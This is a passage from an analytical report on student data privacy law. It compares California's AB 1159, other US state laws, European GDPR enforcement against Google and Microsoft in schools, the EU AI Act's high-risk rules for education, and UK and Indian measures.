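Until AB 1159, families depended on California's attorney general to enforce SOPIPA. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law* (2026) reports only one public enforcement action in a decade, the 2025 settlement with Illuminate Education. That case was about a data breach, so the state has apparently never publicly enforced the ban on selling data. Internet Safety Labs found that advertising was widespread in school apps even in states with laws like California's, which suggests that the lack of enforcement was not because every company obeyed the law.

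AB 1159 adds a private right of action. A pupil who has suffered actual damages can recover the greater of those damages or $500 per violation, plus punitive damages and legal fees. Families can also sue as a class. They must first give the company 60 days' notice, and an individual case cannot continue if the company fixes the problem in that time. To stop a class action, the company must also try to identify the other affected pupils, offer them the same remedy and end the violation.

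The Illuminate breach exposed data on more than 434,000 Californian pupils, and the state's settlement came to about $7.50 for each of them. At $500 each, the total would be $217 million. But only pupils who had suffered actual damages would count towards that total, and many victims of a breach cannot show that they lost anything.

The requirement is an even bigger obstacle to enforcing the AI ban. A student whose essay helped train a model has usually lost no money and will probably never learn that it was used. If she does, it is unclear how the company could put things right within 60 days without destroying the model, as the federal order required Edmodo to do. A California court could perhaps order the same.

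### Who fought over the bill

Unions representing teachers, college lecturers, nurses and school employees backed AB 1159, as did several privacy and civil rights groups. Their best argument on AI was that the largest suppliers already promise schools not to train on student data. California State University got that promise in its nearly $17 million contract with OpenAI. A small district has far less bargaining power, but the bill gives its pupils similar protection without negotiation.

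The California Chamber of Commerce, the technology trade groups TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, and the testing companies College Board and ACT opposed the bill. The trade groups mainly feared expensive lawsuits. The College Board said the bill would make it harder to send test scores to scholarship programmes and would stop adult students from making decisions about their own data. It also had a commercial interest, because it licenses students' names, contact details, ethnicity and scores to colleges that want to recruit them.

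The final text of AB 1159 gives testing companies some of what they wanted. They may sell pupils' information to schools, colleges and scholarship organisations under a written contract, if the sale is solely for purposes such as admissions or financial aid and benefits the pupil. The 2014 law had no such exception, so the bill loosens the ban on sale for testing companies, although they now find it much harder to claim that the law does not cover them.

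The Assembly approved the final version by 70 votes to 4, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Echelman (2026) reported in *Tech companies are selling kids' data* that the stricter rules would start in 2027. The changes for schools take effect on 1 January, and a new chapter giving college students similar protection follows on 1 July. As of December 2026, no family had been able to use the new right to sue.

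### New York, Illinois and Florida

Other states have relied more on contracts, publication and parental permission.

| | Mainly binds | What parents get | Who can act against a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, with AB 1159 | Companies | Retention policy on request | Attorney general; pupils with actual damages |
| New York, Education Law 2-d | Schools and their contractors | Bill of rights and a summary of each contract | State education department; attorney general |
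| Illinois, SOPPA | Schools and companies | Published contracts and lists of recipients | Attorney general |
| Florida, 2026 AI rule | Schools | Notice and a choice before pupils use AI tools | The rule is aimed at schools |

New York's Education Law 2-d, passed in 2014, requires every district to publish a parents' bill of rights, which includes a ban on selling student data or releasing them for commercial purposes. For each contract involving student data, the district must also publish a summary of what the company may use the data for, where it stores them, how it supervises subcontractors and what happens to the data when the contract ends. Contractors must encrypt the data and follow a written security plan.

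The state's regulations require a contractor to tell the school about a breach within seven days of discovering it. PowerSchool's notice would have missed that deadline, and Instructure's notice of the first Canvas intrusion would have just met it. The state can fine contractors and bar them from accessing student data for up to five years.

New York has used its law against the kind of data sale that California has not publicly pursued. In 2024, the College Board agreed to pay $750,000 for sharing and selling student data, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's attorney general said the company had improperly shared information about more than 237,000 students in 2019, so the penalty was a little over $3 per student. The law covered the College Board because its contracts with New York schools made it a contractor. It does not cover a company as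 a contractor if the company gets data from students without any agreement with their school.

Illinois's Student Online Personal Protection Act (SOPPA) resembles California's law, but an amendment that took effect in July 2021 requires much more disclosure. Schools must post their written agreements with operators online, along with lists of the data each operator collects and the other companies that receive it. Operators must update their lists of recipients twice a year. If the girl with the *Macbeth* essay lived in Illinois, her father could check such a list for OpenAI without asking anyone. He might not see the whole contract, though, because the school and company can agree to remove some terms from the published copy, including those on security and on who pays for a breach.

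After a breach, an Illinois operator has up to 30 days to tell the school, which then has up to another 30 to tell parents, so a family might wait two months. SOPPA also keeps "primarily" and "designed and marketed" in its definition of an operator, so companies can make the same argument that AB 1159 was written to defeat. Parents cannot sue under SOPPA, so they have to rely on other laws, as the students in the Naviance case did.

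Florida also has a law modelled on SOPIPA. On 16 September 2026, the state's Board of Education voted to make districts and charter schools add AI requirements to their internet safety policies, according to WLRN's *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges* (2026). Parents will have to opt in before pupils interact directly with AI teaching tools (Saunders, *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*, 2026). This goes further than the opt-out that most parents wanted in CDT's survey, and a child whose parents never return the form may miss the lesson.

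The rule's definition leaves out many of the products that worry parents. The Florida Department of Education's text covers generative AI that schools make available to pupils for purposes such as tutoring and feedback. It excludes systems that do not interact with students and those used to analyse, classify, predict or detect things from existing data. A chatbot tutor therefore needs a parent's permission, but software that marks essays after pupils hand them in or monitors pupils' screens probably does not. The Florida Education Association, the state's main teachers' union, wanted parents to hear about "all potential uses of AI" in schools, according to Route Fifty (2026).

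A Florida parent who opts in allows the child to use the tool, but this permission does little to limit what the company does with the conversation. For that, the parent must rely on other laws and the school's contract.

### Other state measures of 2025 and 2026

Several recent state measures call for school policies or guidance on AI but place no new limits on companies. Ohio's 2025 budget law required every public district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026. Illinois passed a law the same year ordering its education board to produce guidance on AI in schools, including AI's effects on student privacy. Such policies can help teachers, but a company that breaks its promises does not violate a district's AI policy.

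Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) describes a law that lets families opt out of school laptops, which would also reduce the data those laptops collect. California's privacy agency has issued rules on automated decisions, such as using AI in admissions, although The Markup reports that the agency weakened them under pressure from businesses, lawmakers and Newsom. The rules apply to businesses, so they probably don't cover a public school that uses software to place pupils in reading groups.

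### The burden on small companies

Technology companies complain, with some justification, that differing state rules burden small suppliers. A start-up that sells a tutoring app in three states must prepare a security plan for New York, keep a public list of recipients of student data for Illinois and write a retention policy for California. AB 1159 also creates differences among California's nearly 1,000 school districts, because a company using de-identified data must follow each district's own standard if it has one.

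However, most of these duties add to one another without conflicting. A company that reports every breach within seven days meets the deadlines in both New York and Illinois, and one list of subprocessors can serve every customer. The ban on AI training should have little effect on a start-up that rents its model and never trains one. State laws can also save work. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Privacy for every student* argues that a single statewide minimum replaces separate negotiations over the same terms, which would help small suppliers as well as schools.

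If states had waited for Congress, teenagers would not have the limits that California placed on companies in 2014 and other states then copied. But states have done much less to enforce these laws than to pass them. This weakens the claim that they have filled the gap in federal law, and it suggests that many small companies have so far faced little risk from breaking the state laws.

Small companies have a stronger complaint about the right to sue, which changes that risk. An app with 20,000 Californian pupils could face a claim for $10 million over one violation, more than many start-ups are worth. The 60-day period to fix problems and the need to prove actual damages make such a claim unlikely to succeed in full, but a company might still have to pay lawyers to show that. California could have protected small firms by capping damages according to company size, while still giving their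 pupils the same privacy rules as Google's.

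## European data protection law applied to Google and Microsoft in schools

The GDPR is the main privacy law for schools in the European Union. Since May 2018 it has applied to public and private schools and to their suppliers. National data protection authorities enforce it and can impose fines and ban the use of a product. Families can also sue under the GDPR, which they can't do under FERPA or COPPA. Denmark's authority spent more than five years on Google's school products, and Austria's has ruled twice against Microsoft.

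### The rules for schools

FERPA mostly limits who may receive a school's records, whereas the GDPR requires a school to have one of six lawful bases for each thing it does with a pupil's data. Public schools normally rely on the basis for tasks in the public interest, which requires the use to be necessary for a task grounded in EU or national law, such as teaching. A school may therefore have a basis for storing the *Macbeth* essay so that a teacher can mark it, but not for giving it to a company that wants to develop a new product.

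Purpose limitation stops an organisation from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one it stated when it collected them. The right of access lets a pupil, or a parent acting for the child, ask the controller for a copy of the data and find out why it uses them and who received them. The controller normally has a month to answer. The right covers all personal data, including the activity logs that American schools do not always treat as education records.

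Before a school uses personal data in a way that is likely to put pupils at high risk, it must write an impact assessment that describes the data, the purposes and the risks. If it cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts. Data that leave Europe must keep essentially the same protection, which organisations usually try to secure through standard contract clauses. In July 2023, the European Commission approved transfers to American companies that join a certification scheme, but this approval does not cover transfers to a subprocessor in India, for example.

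The GDPR also covers data that many American contracts exclude. If a company replaces a pupil's name with a code but can still link the code to the pupil, the data remain personal.

### Why consent is weak when a school requires the product

Consent is valid under the GDPR only if the person can refuse without negative consequences. A parent who refuses the software that the whole class uses may leave the child with nothing to work on, and may worry about annoying the teacher. In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority fined a municipality that had tested facial recognition to take attendance in one class. The parents had agreed, but the authority found that families depended too much on the school for their consent to be valid.

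In the United States, by contrast, COPPA allows a school to consent in the parents' place. European public schools usually avoid the need for consent by relying on their teaching task as the legal basis. Parents then cannot veto the use, but they can object, and the school must show compelling reasons to continue. The use must also be necessary for teaching, a requirement that nobody can waive and that decided the Danish case.

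### The ban in Helsingør

DK Nyt (2024), a news service for Danish local government, traces the case to 2019, when a father in Helsingør (Elsinore) complained that his child's school had set up a YouTube account for the child. According to DK Nyt, the municipality reported the matter to the data protection authority in 2020, and the authority responded with serious criticism and an order to assess the risks.

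On 14 July 2022, Denmark's data protection authority banned Helsingør municipality from processing personal data with Chromebooks and Google Workspace for Education. Google's use of the data was part of the problem, but *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace* (EDPB, 2022), a summary from the board of European data protection authorities, also lists breaches of the rules on impact assessments, choosing a processor and transfers abroad. The municipality had until 3 August to stop the processing and delete the data it had already transferred (Corrales Compagnucci, 2024).

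The authority upheld the ban in August but suspended it on 8 September, after Helsingør had identified faults in its own set-up. In place of the ban, the authority issued four orders requiring Helsingør to clarify its contract with Google, map the data that went to the company, update its impact assessment and give dates for fixing any remaining problems. By late October, 52 other municipalities had received the same orders, including one that received them by mistake.

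KL, the association of Danish municipalities, answered for all of them. It needed several extensions and sent its full reply, with 32 annexes, in June 2023.

In January 2023, more than three years after his complaint, the father, Jesper Graugaard, was still finding faults in the school's settings himself. He wrote that it was not sustainable for him to act as the municipality's data protection officer.

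### What Google received and what the authority forbade

The mapping exercise showed that Google was a processor for some data and a controller for the rest. Datatilsynet, the Danish authority, set out these findings in its decision of 30 January 2024, *Brug af Google Chromebooks og Workspace for Education* (2024).

| Google's role in Danish schools, 2023 | Pupils' documents and other content | Data about how pupils use the product |
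|---|---|---|
| Workspace for Education | Processor | Controller |
| Chrome Education Upgrade | Processor | Controller |
| ChromeOS, the laptops' operating system | Controller | Controller |
| Chrome browser | Controller | Controller |

Most of the data that Google used for its own purposes were telemetry, such as the laptop's settings and how each pupil used the apps and the browser. The municipalities' contracts did not cover ChromeOS or the browser, so Google's general terms applied instead. For ChromeOS, Google made those terms with each user, in this case the pupils, including seven-year-olds, and their parents, rather than with the municipalities that had bought the laptops.

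Datatilsynet accepted that the municipalities could share pupils' data with Google to deliver its services and make them more secure and reliable. It found no legal basis for sharing the data to maintain and improve the products, measure the performance of ChromeOS and Chrome, or develop new features for them. The permitted purposes are hard to separate from the others in practice, because a single browser fix can both increase reliability and improve the product.

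KL argued that all of it should be allowed because Danish law expects schools to use digital tools in every subject, and tools that nobody improves soon become useless. Google added that its engineers had no interest in any particular pupil and studied large datasets with coded identifiers. The authority agreed that this made the use less intrusive and that learning tools must develop. But ChromeOS and Chrome are offered to the general public, so the pupils' data also strengthened Google's position in the wider market, and the pupils had no choice about using the software. Nothing in the school law, whose relevant provisions date from 1993, suggested that parliament had intended this.

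KL also wanted to judge the case in two steps, first asking whether the municipalities could share data to get the service and then treating any further use as Google's responsibility. Datatilsynet rejected this because the municipalities knew about the further uses when they shared the data. Accepting the argument would have let a school share data for almost any purpose as long as the contract also included a useful service.

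The reasoning in the Danish decision probably also applies to AI training, which the decision did not address. A Danish municipality would struggle to find a legal basis for giving a provider pupils' usage data to train a general-purpose model, even with names removed. California's SOPIPA, by contrast, expressly lets companies use identifiable data to improve their own product. The Danish reasoning will also matter if Google launches its search history settings for European school accounts in 2027 as planned.

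### What changed in Denmark

The authority gave the municipalities until 1 August 2024 to comply and suggested three ways to do so. The municipalities could stop sending the data to Google, which would probably require Google to build a way to turn off the transfer; Google could stop the disputed uses; or parliament could pass a law allowing them. Ignoring such an order is a criminal offence in Denmark, punishable by a fine or up to six months in prison.

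All three solutions depended on somebody other than the municipalities. In February KL asked the government for a new legal basis, and ministers promised in May to reply by July. Google acted first, and in June KL announced that the company had agreed to stop using the data for the forbidden purposes. Allan Frank, a lawyer and security specialist at the authority, told DK Nyt that the municipalities would also need sensible ways to check that Google complied. That is difficult because the processing happens on Google's servers.

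The authority later accepted that the municipalities had met the January order, and DK Nyt reported that schools finally had approval. But the authority was still waiting for the European board's opinion on how much a controller must know about its subprocessors.

In its next decision, on 29 January 2026, the authority expressed serious criticism of 51 municipalities, this time focusing on what they knew and had documented about Google's subprocessors outside the EU (Goldschmieding, 2026, *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark*). It found breaches of the rules on lawfulness, transparency and the use of processors. It also warned that a municipality will probably break the law if it does not use the settings KL has specified, or if subprocessors outside Europe cannot protect the data as well as European law requires.

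Danish schools can therefore keep using Google's products, but only with the right settings and better paperwork. Goldschmieding describes the decision as the last part of the case. The authority said the case could have been avoided if the municipalities had made the usual assessments before buying. It added that a controller cannot lawfully buy and use a product if it cannot find out what the product does with personal data.

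On the same day, the authority published advice on contracts in which a supplier reserves the right to send data abroad in special cases. A controller that leaves such a vague clause in place may be treated as having accepted it, and could in principle face criminal liability for an unlawful transfer. The authority told controllers to clarify the clause, forbid the transfers or have the clause removed. A large city may be able to get Google to agree to this, but it may be harder for Læsø, an island municipality in the case with fewer than 2,000 inhabitants.

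### The Austrian access request

In Austria, the father of a pupil who used Microsoft 365 Education wanted to know what data the product processed about his child. Microsoft referred him to the school, which could tell him very little because it had no access to the information Microsoft held. The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb then filed a complaint on the pupil's behalf against the school, the local board of education, the education ministry and Microsoft's American parent company.

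noyb's *C079-01 Microsoft Corporation*, a timeline of the case, shows how slowly it moved. The organisation filed the complaint in June 2024 and asked for an early hearing because the authority was supposed to decide within six months. Microsoft replied that it was not available until March 2025 and did not appear at the hearing in January. The authority questioned the company separately that spring. Microsoft argued that it was generally not the controller, which would have left the schools and the ministry to answer for the product.

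Austria's data protection authority, the DSB (2025), ruled in October 2025 that the school and the ministry were controllers but the board of education was not. It found that the school and the ministry had violated the pupil's right of access by giving an incomplete answer, and had failed to provide the information that controllers must give people when collecting their data.

According to noyb, the authority ordered Microsoft as well as the school and the ministry to comply with the access request. It also ordered the deletion of data from tracking cookies, small files that websites can use to recognise a browser. Noyb says Microsoft also had to disclose whether it had passed the pupil's data to LinkedIn, OpenAI or the advertising technology company Xandr, information the school was unlikely to have.

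Microsoft appealed on 11 November 2025. In Austria, an appeal normally suspends such a decision, so the family may have had to keep waiting for its answer. No court appears to have ruled by December 2026.

### The Austrian cookie decision

The second complaint concerned the cookies themselves. In January 2026, the authority found that Microsoft had placed them on the pupil's device without consent, which was enough to break the law. noyb (2026) reports that, according to Microsoft's documentation, these cookies analyse behaviour, collect browser data and are used for advertising, though this does not prove that the pupil saw a targeted advertisement. heise online's *Not allowed* reports only that the cookies could be used to track children for advertising.

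The authority gave Microsoft four weeks to stop using cookies that were not technically necessary, according to AFP. Microsoft told AFP that it was reviewing the decision and that the product met the required data protection standards. The order formally protects only the pupil who complained, though Microsoft would find it hard to defend the same cookies on other pupils' devices. Because consent is such a weak basis for tracking in schools, it is safest for providers to leave optional tracking out of the school version.

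The ruling on jurisdiction may matter more than the one on cookies. When a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country of its main European establishment normally leads the case, and for Microsoft and Google that country is Ireland. Microsoft argued that its Irish subsidiary was in charge of Microsoft 365 in Europe. The Austrian authority found that the American parent made the relevant decisions, so it could rule on the company without deferring to Ireland. The Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, so noyb exaggerates when it says American companies prefer Ireland because its regulator hardly enforces the law. Still, a family in Vienna will find it easier to bring a case at home.

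### Responsibility without control

Google acknowledged that it was a controller for much of the Danish data, while Microsoft denied being one in Austria. In both countries, a school or municipality becomes the controller by choosing the product. It then has to justify every use of the data and answer parents' questions, even though only the provider can see or change much of what happens to the data.

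The Austrian school and ministry both said they had not known about the tracking cookies before the complaints. They could perhaps have found the cookies, which anyone can inspect on a laptop, but they could not have inspected what happened on Microsoft's servers. Similarly, in Denmark even the municipalities' joint experts needed Google's help to describe the data flows. The Danish authority also warned that the contracts' complexity was itself a risk, because municipalities might overlook the effects of a small change.

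Controllers' legal answer to this problem is to refuse any product they cannot understand. Datatilsynet insisted that neither a supplier's market position nor the use of a standard product excuses a breach. It is right in principle, because otherwise the largest companies would face the weakest rules. In practice, though, a school that leaves Google will probably consider Microsoft, and IAPP's *Denmark's DPA explains system migration concerns following Chromebook case* (2024) reports that Datatilsynet saw a "corresponding issue" with Microsoft.

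### What enforcement achieved and whom it burdened

The clearest result came in Denmark, where Google gave up uses of pupils' data that it had described as part of its normal business, and the municipalities learned for the first time exactly which data went where. No American regulator has obtained a comparable concession from Google on school telemetry. But it took until 2024 to deal with a practice that came under scrutiny after a 2019 complaint, and the question of subprocessors took until 2026. The Austrian decisions came faster, after 16 and 19 months, but Microsoft's appeal has left the first one in doubt.

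The main burdens on the Danish municipalities were work and uncertainty. They had to document Google's products as well as their own use of them, and for several months in 2024 schools did not know whether pupils could use their Chromebooks after the summer holidays.

Iceland also applies the GDPR, and its data protection authority fined five municipalities over their schools' use of Google Workspace for Education. EDPB's *Icelandic SA* reports that Reykjavík was fined 2 million krónur, roughly €13,000. The five fines totaled 12.8 million krónur, according to IAPP's *Iceland DPA issues ISK12.8M in edtech fines*. The municipalities, not Google, paid these fines, using money that could otherwise have gone to their schools.

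European authorities fine public bodies fairly often. *GDPR Enforcement in Public Sector & Education* (2026), a count by the law firm CMS, lists 327 fines totalling more than €37 million, an average of about €113,000. The count includes police officers and mayors as well as schools and universities, so it is a poor guide to what a typical school risks.

Critics can fairly object that such orders burden the weaker party. The Danish authority ordered municipalities to stop data flows, though it admitted that they probably could not do so without Google's help, and only the municipalities faced the threat of prosecution. An order against Google would have applied directly to the company that could change the software, and might have protected pupils in other countries too.

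Still, the orders gave the municipalities a reason to bargain together and a credible threat to leave, both of which they had lacked. Google had little reason to rewrite its terms for Helsingør alone, but more than 50 municipalities faced a deadline after which they could not lawfully continue. Folketinget's *Chromebook-sagen* (2024), a set of slides from a parliamentary meeting that June, recommended that public authorities cooperate when dealing with large suppliers and that politicians examine the competition problems. Dutch education bodies had already won changes from Google in 2021 by negotiating jointly, without a ban.

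It would be better to hold schools responsible for what they can control, such as which products they buy, which settings they use and what teachers upload. Authorities would pursue the provider for tracking, sharing data with undisclosed recipients and using it for its own purposes. The Austrian decisions come close to this, because they hold the school to its duty to answer parents and order Microsoft to supply the information. If Microsoft wins its appeal by showing that it is not the controller, parents will again have to rely on a school that does not have this information.

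## The EU AI Act and international standards for AI in schools

In Denmark and Austria, authorities examined Google's and Microsoft's products only after schools had started using them. The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to check some AI systems before selling them in the EU, wherever the company is based. It bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for uses it classifies as high-risk, and leaves most other AI lightly regulated. Several school uses are high-risk, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for them until December 2027.

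### The four high-risk uses

The Act's list for education, which Media and Learning (2026) quotes, covers AI intended to decide who gets into a school or which school they attend, evaluate what students have learned, assess what level of education they should receive, or detect cheating during tests. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gave examples of each use.

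| Use | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Admission and assignment | Software that assigns pupils to schools by address, places and siblings | A chatbot that answers questions about how to apply |
| Evaluating learning | Software that proposes marks for work that counts towards a final grade | Pronunciation feedback that teachers do not use for grades |
| Assessing level | A test that recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | Course suggestions for students, based on their own stated interests |
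| Detecting cheating in tests | Exam monitoring by facial recognition and keystroke analysis | A plagiarism check on homework |

The last row is hard to defend from a pupil's point of view, because a false accusation of copying an essay can do as much damage as a false accusation of cheating in an exam. The Commission's reason is that the Act refers to tests, and nobody monitors a pupil live while she writes an essay at home.

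A company cannot take its product off the list just by requiring a teacher to approve the result. It can claim an exemption if the software only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, spots unusual patterns in past human decisions, or prepares for an assessment. For example, a program that averages a pupil's marks qualifies. Software cannot be exempt if it profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. The Commission expects that software used in schools will often do this.

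Some of the examples are hard to reconcile with these rules. The draft exempts software that analyses a pupil's keystrokes and mouse movements to confirm an exam supervisor's suspicion of cheating, on the grounds that it improves finished human work. But judging whether someone's behaviour is "consistent with cheating" closely resembles profiling. A companion document, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

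### The ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A webcam program that reports which pupils look bored is therefore illegal in an EU school, even if every parent agrees. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though for small companies the maximum is the lower of the two.

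The Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices limit the ban on inferring emotions to systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing patterns. A reading program that used a child's voice to judge whether she was anxious would fall under the ban, but a chatbot that inferred the same thing from her messages would not. Eye-tracking in an online exam is also allowed if it only follows where the student looks. Software that infers emotions but qualifies for the medical or safety exception can still be high-risk.

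### Duties for companies and schools

Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a company that sells essay-scoring software to schools in the EU must assess the software's risks, including whether it could harm under-18s. The training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Training data made up only of fluent speakers' essays would probably not be representative enough if schools also used the software for pupils still learning the language.

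To find bias in its software, a company may need to know which pupils belong to which group. The Omnibus allows companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if other data would not work. The company cannot pass these data to anyone else and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. Pupils would give up some privacy in return for evidence that the software treats them fairly.

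The company must also write technical documentation on how it designed and tested the system. Regulators can demand this documentation, but parents cannot. Schools get instructions that include the software's accuracy and known limits, which could help a teacher answer a parent's questions.

The software must automatically log events that help to trace faults. The company and the school must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless data protection law or another law requires otherwise. Albuquerque keeps Amira's test recordings for only 48 hours. A log kept for six months need not contain the recording, so it might not show whether the program misheard a child.

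Human oversight means that someone at the school can disregard a score or stop the system, and the school must give this job to people with the necessary training and authority. The Omnibus weakened a broader training duty, which covers all AI systems and not only high-risk ones. Companies and schools must now help their staff understand AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. Few of the American teachers in CDT's survey had been trained to check AI systems, so European schools may need more than encouragement to train theirs.

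A school must tell pupils when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Public schools must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first using such a system, and can reuse parts of their GDPR impact assessment.

If the scoring company rents its AI model, the supplier must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the company needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The duty could give a start-up information and access that it would struggle to negotiate from OpenAI or Google.

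Pupils have a right to an explanation when a school bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the pupil must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The school must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right in the Dun & Bradstreet case, this right also applies when a teacher makes the final decision. It does not remove the technical limits on explaining a grade given by a language model.

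### How the Act would classify three products

Software that marks a final exam is plainly high-risk, and the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring as an example. A reading test like Amira is harder to classify. The draft guidelines cover only summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification or comes at the end of a course or school year, and leave out formative evaluation, which gives pupils feedback as they learn. A reading tool that only helps a child practise is therefore not high-risk. But if a school uses the score to put a child in a slower group or decide what special support they get, the software resembles the placement tests and special education classifiers that the Commission considers high-risk.

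A court may reject the Commission's distinction. The Act covers AI that evaluates learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". An adaptive maths program does this every time it marks an answer and picks the next exercise, yet the Commission says in its draft that such programs should not be high-risk because they generally make no final decisions about a pupil's education. The law, read most naturally, does include them, although exempting them is sensible policy because otherwise almost every practice app would need the full set of checks. The Commission's advice is also not entirely consistent. According to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*, its separate guidelines for schools list progress tracking among the uses that may be high-risk, whereas the draft excludes software that tracks progress to inform teachers.

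If the girl with the *Macbeth* essay lived in the EU and asked a general chatbot for help at home, the chatbot would not be high-risk, because she chose to use it herself. A tutoring chatbot required by her school would not be high-risk either if it only gave feedback. If it also writes a report with grades after each unit, and her teacher uses that report to decide her final mark, the draft treats the chatbot as high-risk.

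The Act is most awkward to apply when a teacher pastes 30 essays into an ordinary chatbot and asks for grades. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on the purpose its provider states in the instructions, marketing and technical documents, which may never mention grading. Anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. Here that would be the school, which doesn't know how the model was trained.

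The original company must normally help the new provider with documents and technical access, but not if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A large AI company could therefore add a sentence to its terms and leave a school with duties the school cannot fulfil. In the United States, the FTC called it unfair when Edmodo used its terms to pass its legal duties on to teachers.

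A lesson-planning tool that drafts a lesson on fractions is not high-risk, because it does not evaluate pupils. It probably stays that way if it also writes quiz questions, because the draft exempts a comparable tool that suggests assessment questions to teachers. It becomes high-risk if it reads pupils' marks and recommends who should join the lower maths group, because it is then assessing pupils' level and profiling them, which rules out an exemption.

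Many start-ups sell planning, tutoring and marking as one package. The Commission would treat connected parts as a single high-risk system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a pupil, so a company could not avoid the rules by splitting its marking software into parts that seem harmless on their own.

### When the duties start

The Omnibus moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, including those in education. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

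Some secondary sources give different start dates. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* says the duties will start by 2 December 2027, or earlier if technical standards are ready. The Commission had proposed something similar, but the adopted law sets a fixed date. Older commentary still gives August 2026, which Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* says is now wrong.

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records its vote on the change on 16 June. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported approval by the Council, which represents national governments, on 29 June. The change entered into force on 27 July, only six days before the old deadline.

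Lawmakers blamed the delay partly on missing standards. A company that follows the EU's official technical standards can presume it complies with the parts of the Act they cover. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

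Many pupils will wait longer than December 2027, because the Act exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a marking program in November 2027 can keep selling it as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities, which should include most public schools, must still comply by 2 August 2030, but programs sold only to private schools have no final deadline. Companies that retrain their models every year may lose the exemption, although they could argue that retraining leaves the design unchanged.

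The right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that define high-risk systems, and the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act except its bans. A parent who asks a school for an explanation today will probably have to rely on the GDPR rather than the AI Act.

### What international bodies offer

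The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. Those countries must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, and take account of children's particular needs. For private companies acting on their own behalf, each country can either apply the convention's duties or take other suitable measures. The convention does not set rules for products such as marking programs.

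The organisation's work on education is more specific. Its 2020 guidelines on children's data in schools are not binding, but they interpret a binding data protection treaty. In 2023, it began work on a legal instrument for AI in education, which could eventually fill the gap in the convention.

UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, has published much advice on AI but no binding rules. Its 2023 guidance on generative AI in education recommends that governments set a minimum age of 13 for pupils to converse independently with such systems, and that schools check whether tools are ethical and suit their teaching. Recommendations have little effect on their own. MagicSchool's terms, for example, let children under 13 use its chatbots through their school. The United States announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

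The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child binds every member state except the United States, which never ratified it. In General Comment 25, published in 2021, the committee that monitors the convention explained how it applies online. The committee wants countries to ban the profiling of children for commercial purposes. It also says that digital surveillance should not be routine or happen without the child's knowledge, and that there should be a right to object to it, including in schools. Much of the monitoring software in American schools would not meet this standard.

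A general comment is not binding, but courts and regulators can use it to interpret laws that are. Families cannot use it to get a company fined. It is more useful to campaigners seeking a national law or lawyers arguing about what an existing law means.

### The United Kingdom and India

The United Kingdom has left the EU, so the AI Act does not apply to its schools, although British companies must follow it when they sell in the EU. The Department for Education, which is responsible for schools in England, published safety expectations for generative AI products in January 2025 and expanded them into standards a year later. Products should filter harmful content throughout a conversation, alert staff to dangerous use and resist attempts to bypass their safeguards. Companies should not use pupils' work for commercial purposes, such as training models, without permission. The 2026 version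 also addresses manipulation, emotional dependence and pupils letting software do their thinking.

These standards cover the tutoring chatbots that the Commission's draft leaves out of the high-risk category, and schools could use them as soon as they appeared. Schools can refuse to buy products that do not meet the standards, but because the standards are not law, a company that ignores them faces no fine for that alone. They also do not cover scoring software that does not use generative AI.

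India based its rules on data protection instead of product safety. Its 2023 data protection act requires a parent's verifiable consent before a company uses the data of anyone under 18, and bans tracking children, monitoring their behaviour or targeting advertisements at them. The maximum penalty for breaking the rules on children is 2 billion rupees. The government published the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to comply with most of them.

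Indian schools are exempt from the parental consent rule and the tracking ban when they monitor pupils for educational activities or safety. Without this exemption, a school would need a parent's permission to record attendance in an app. But "educational activities" could also cover a program that logs every pause and keystroke, the kind of tracking that worries many parents. The rules define an educational institution broadly enough that a tutoring company selling directly to families might also claim the exemption.

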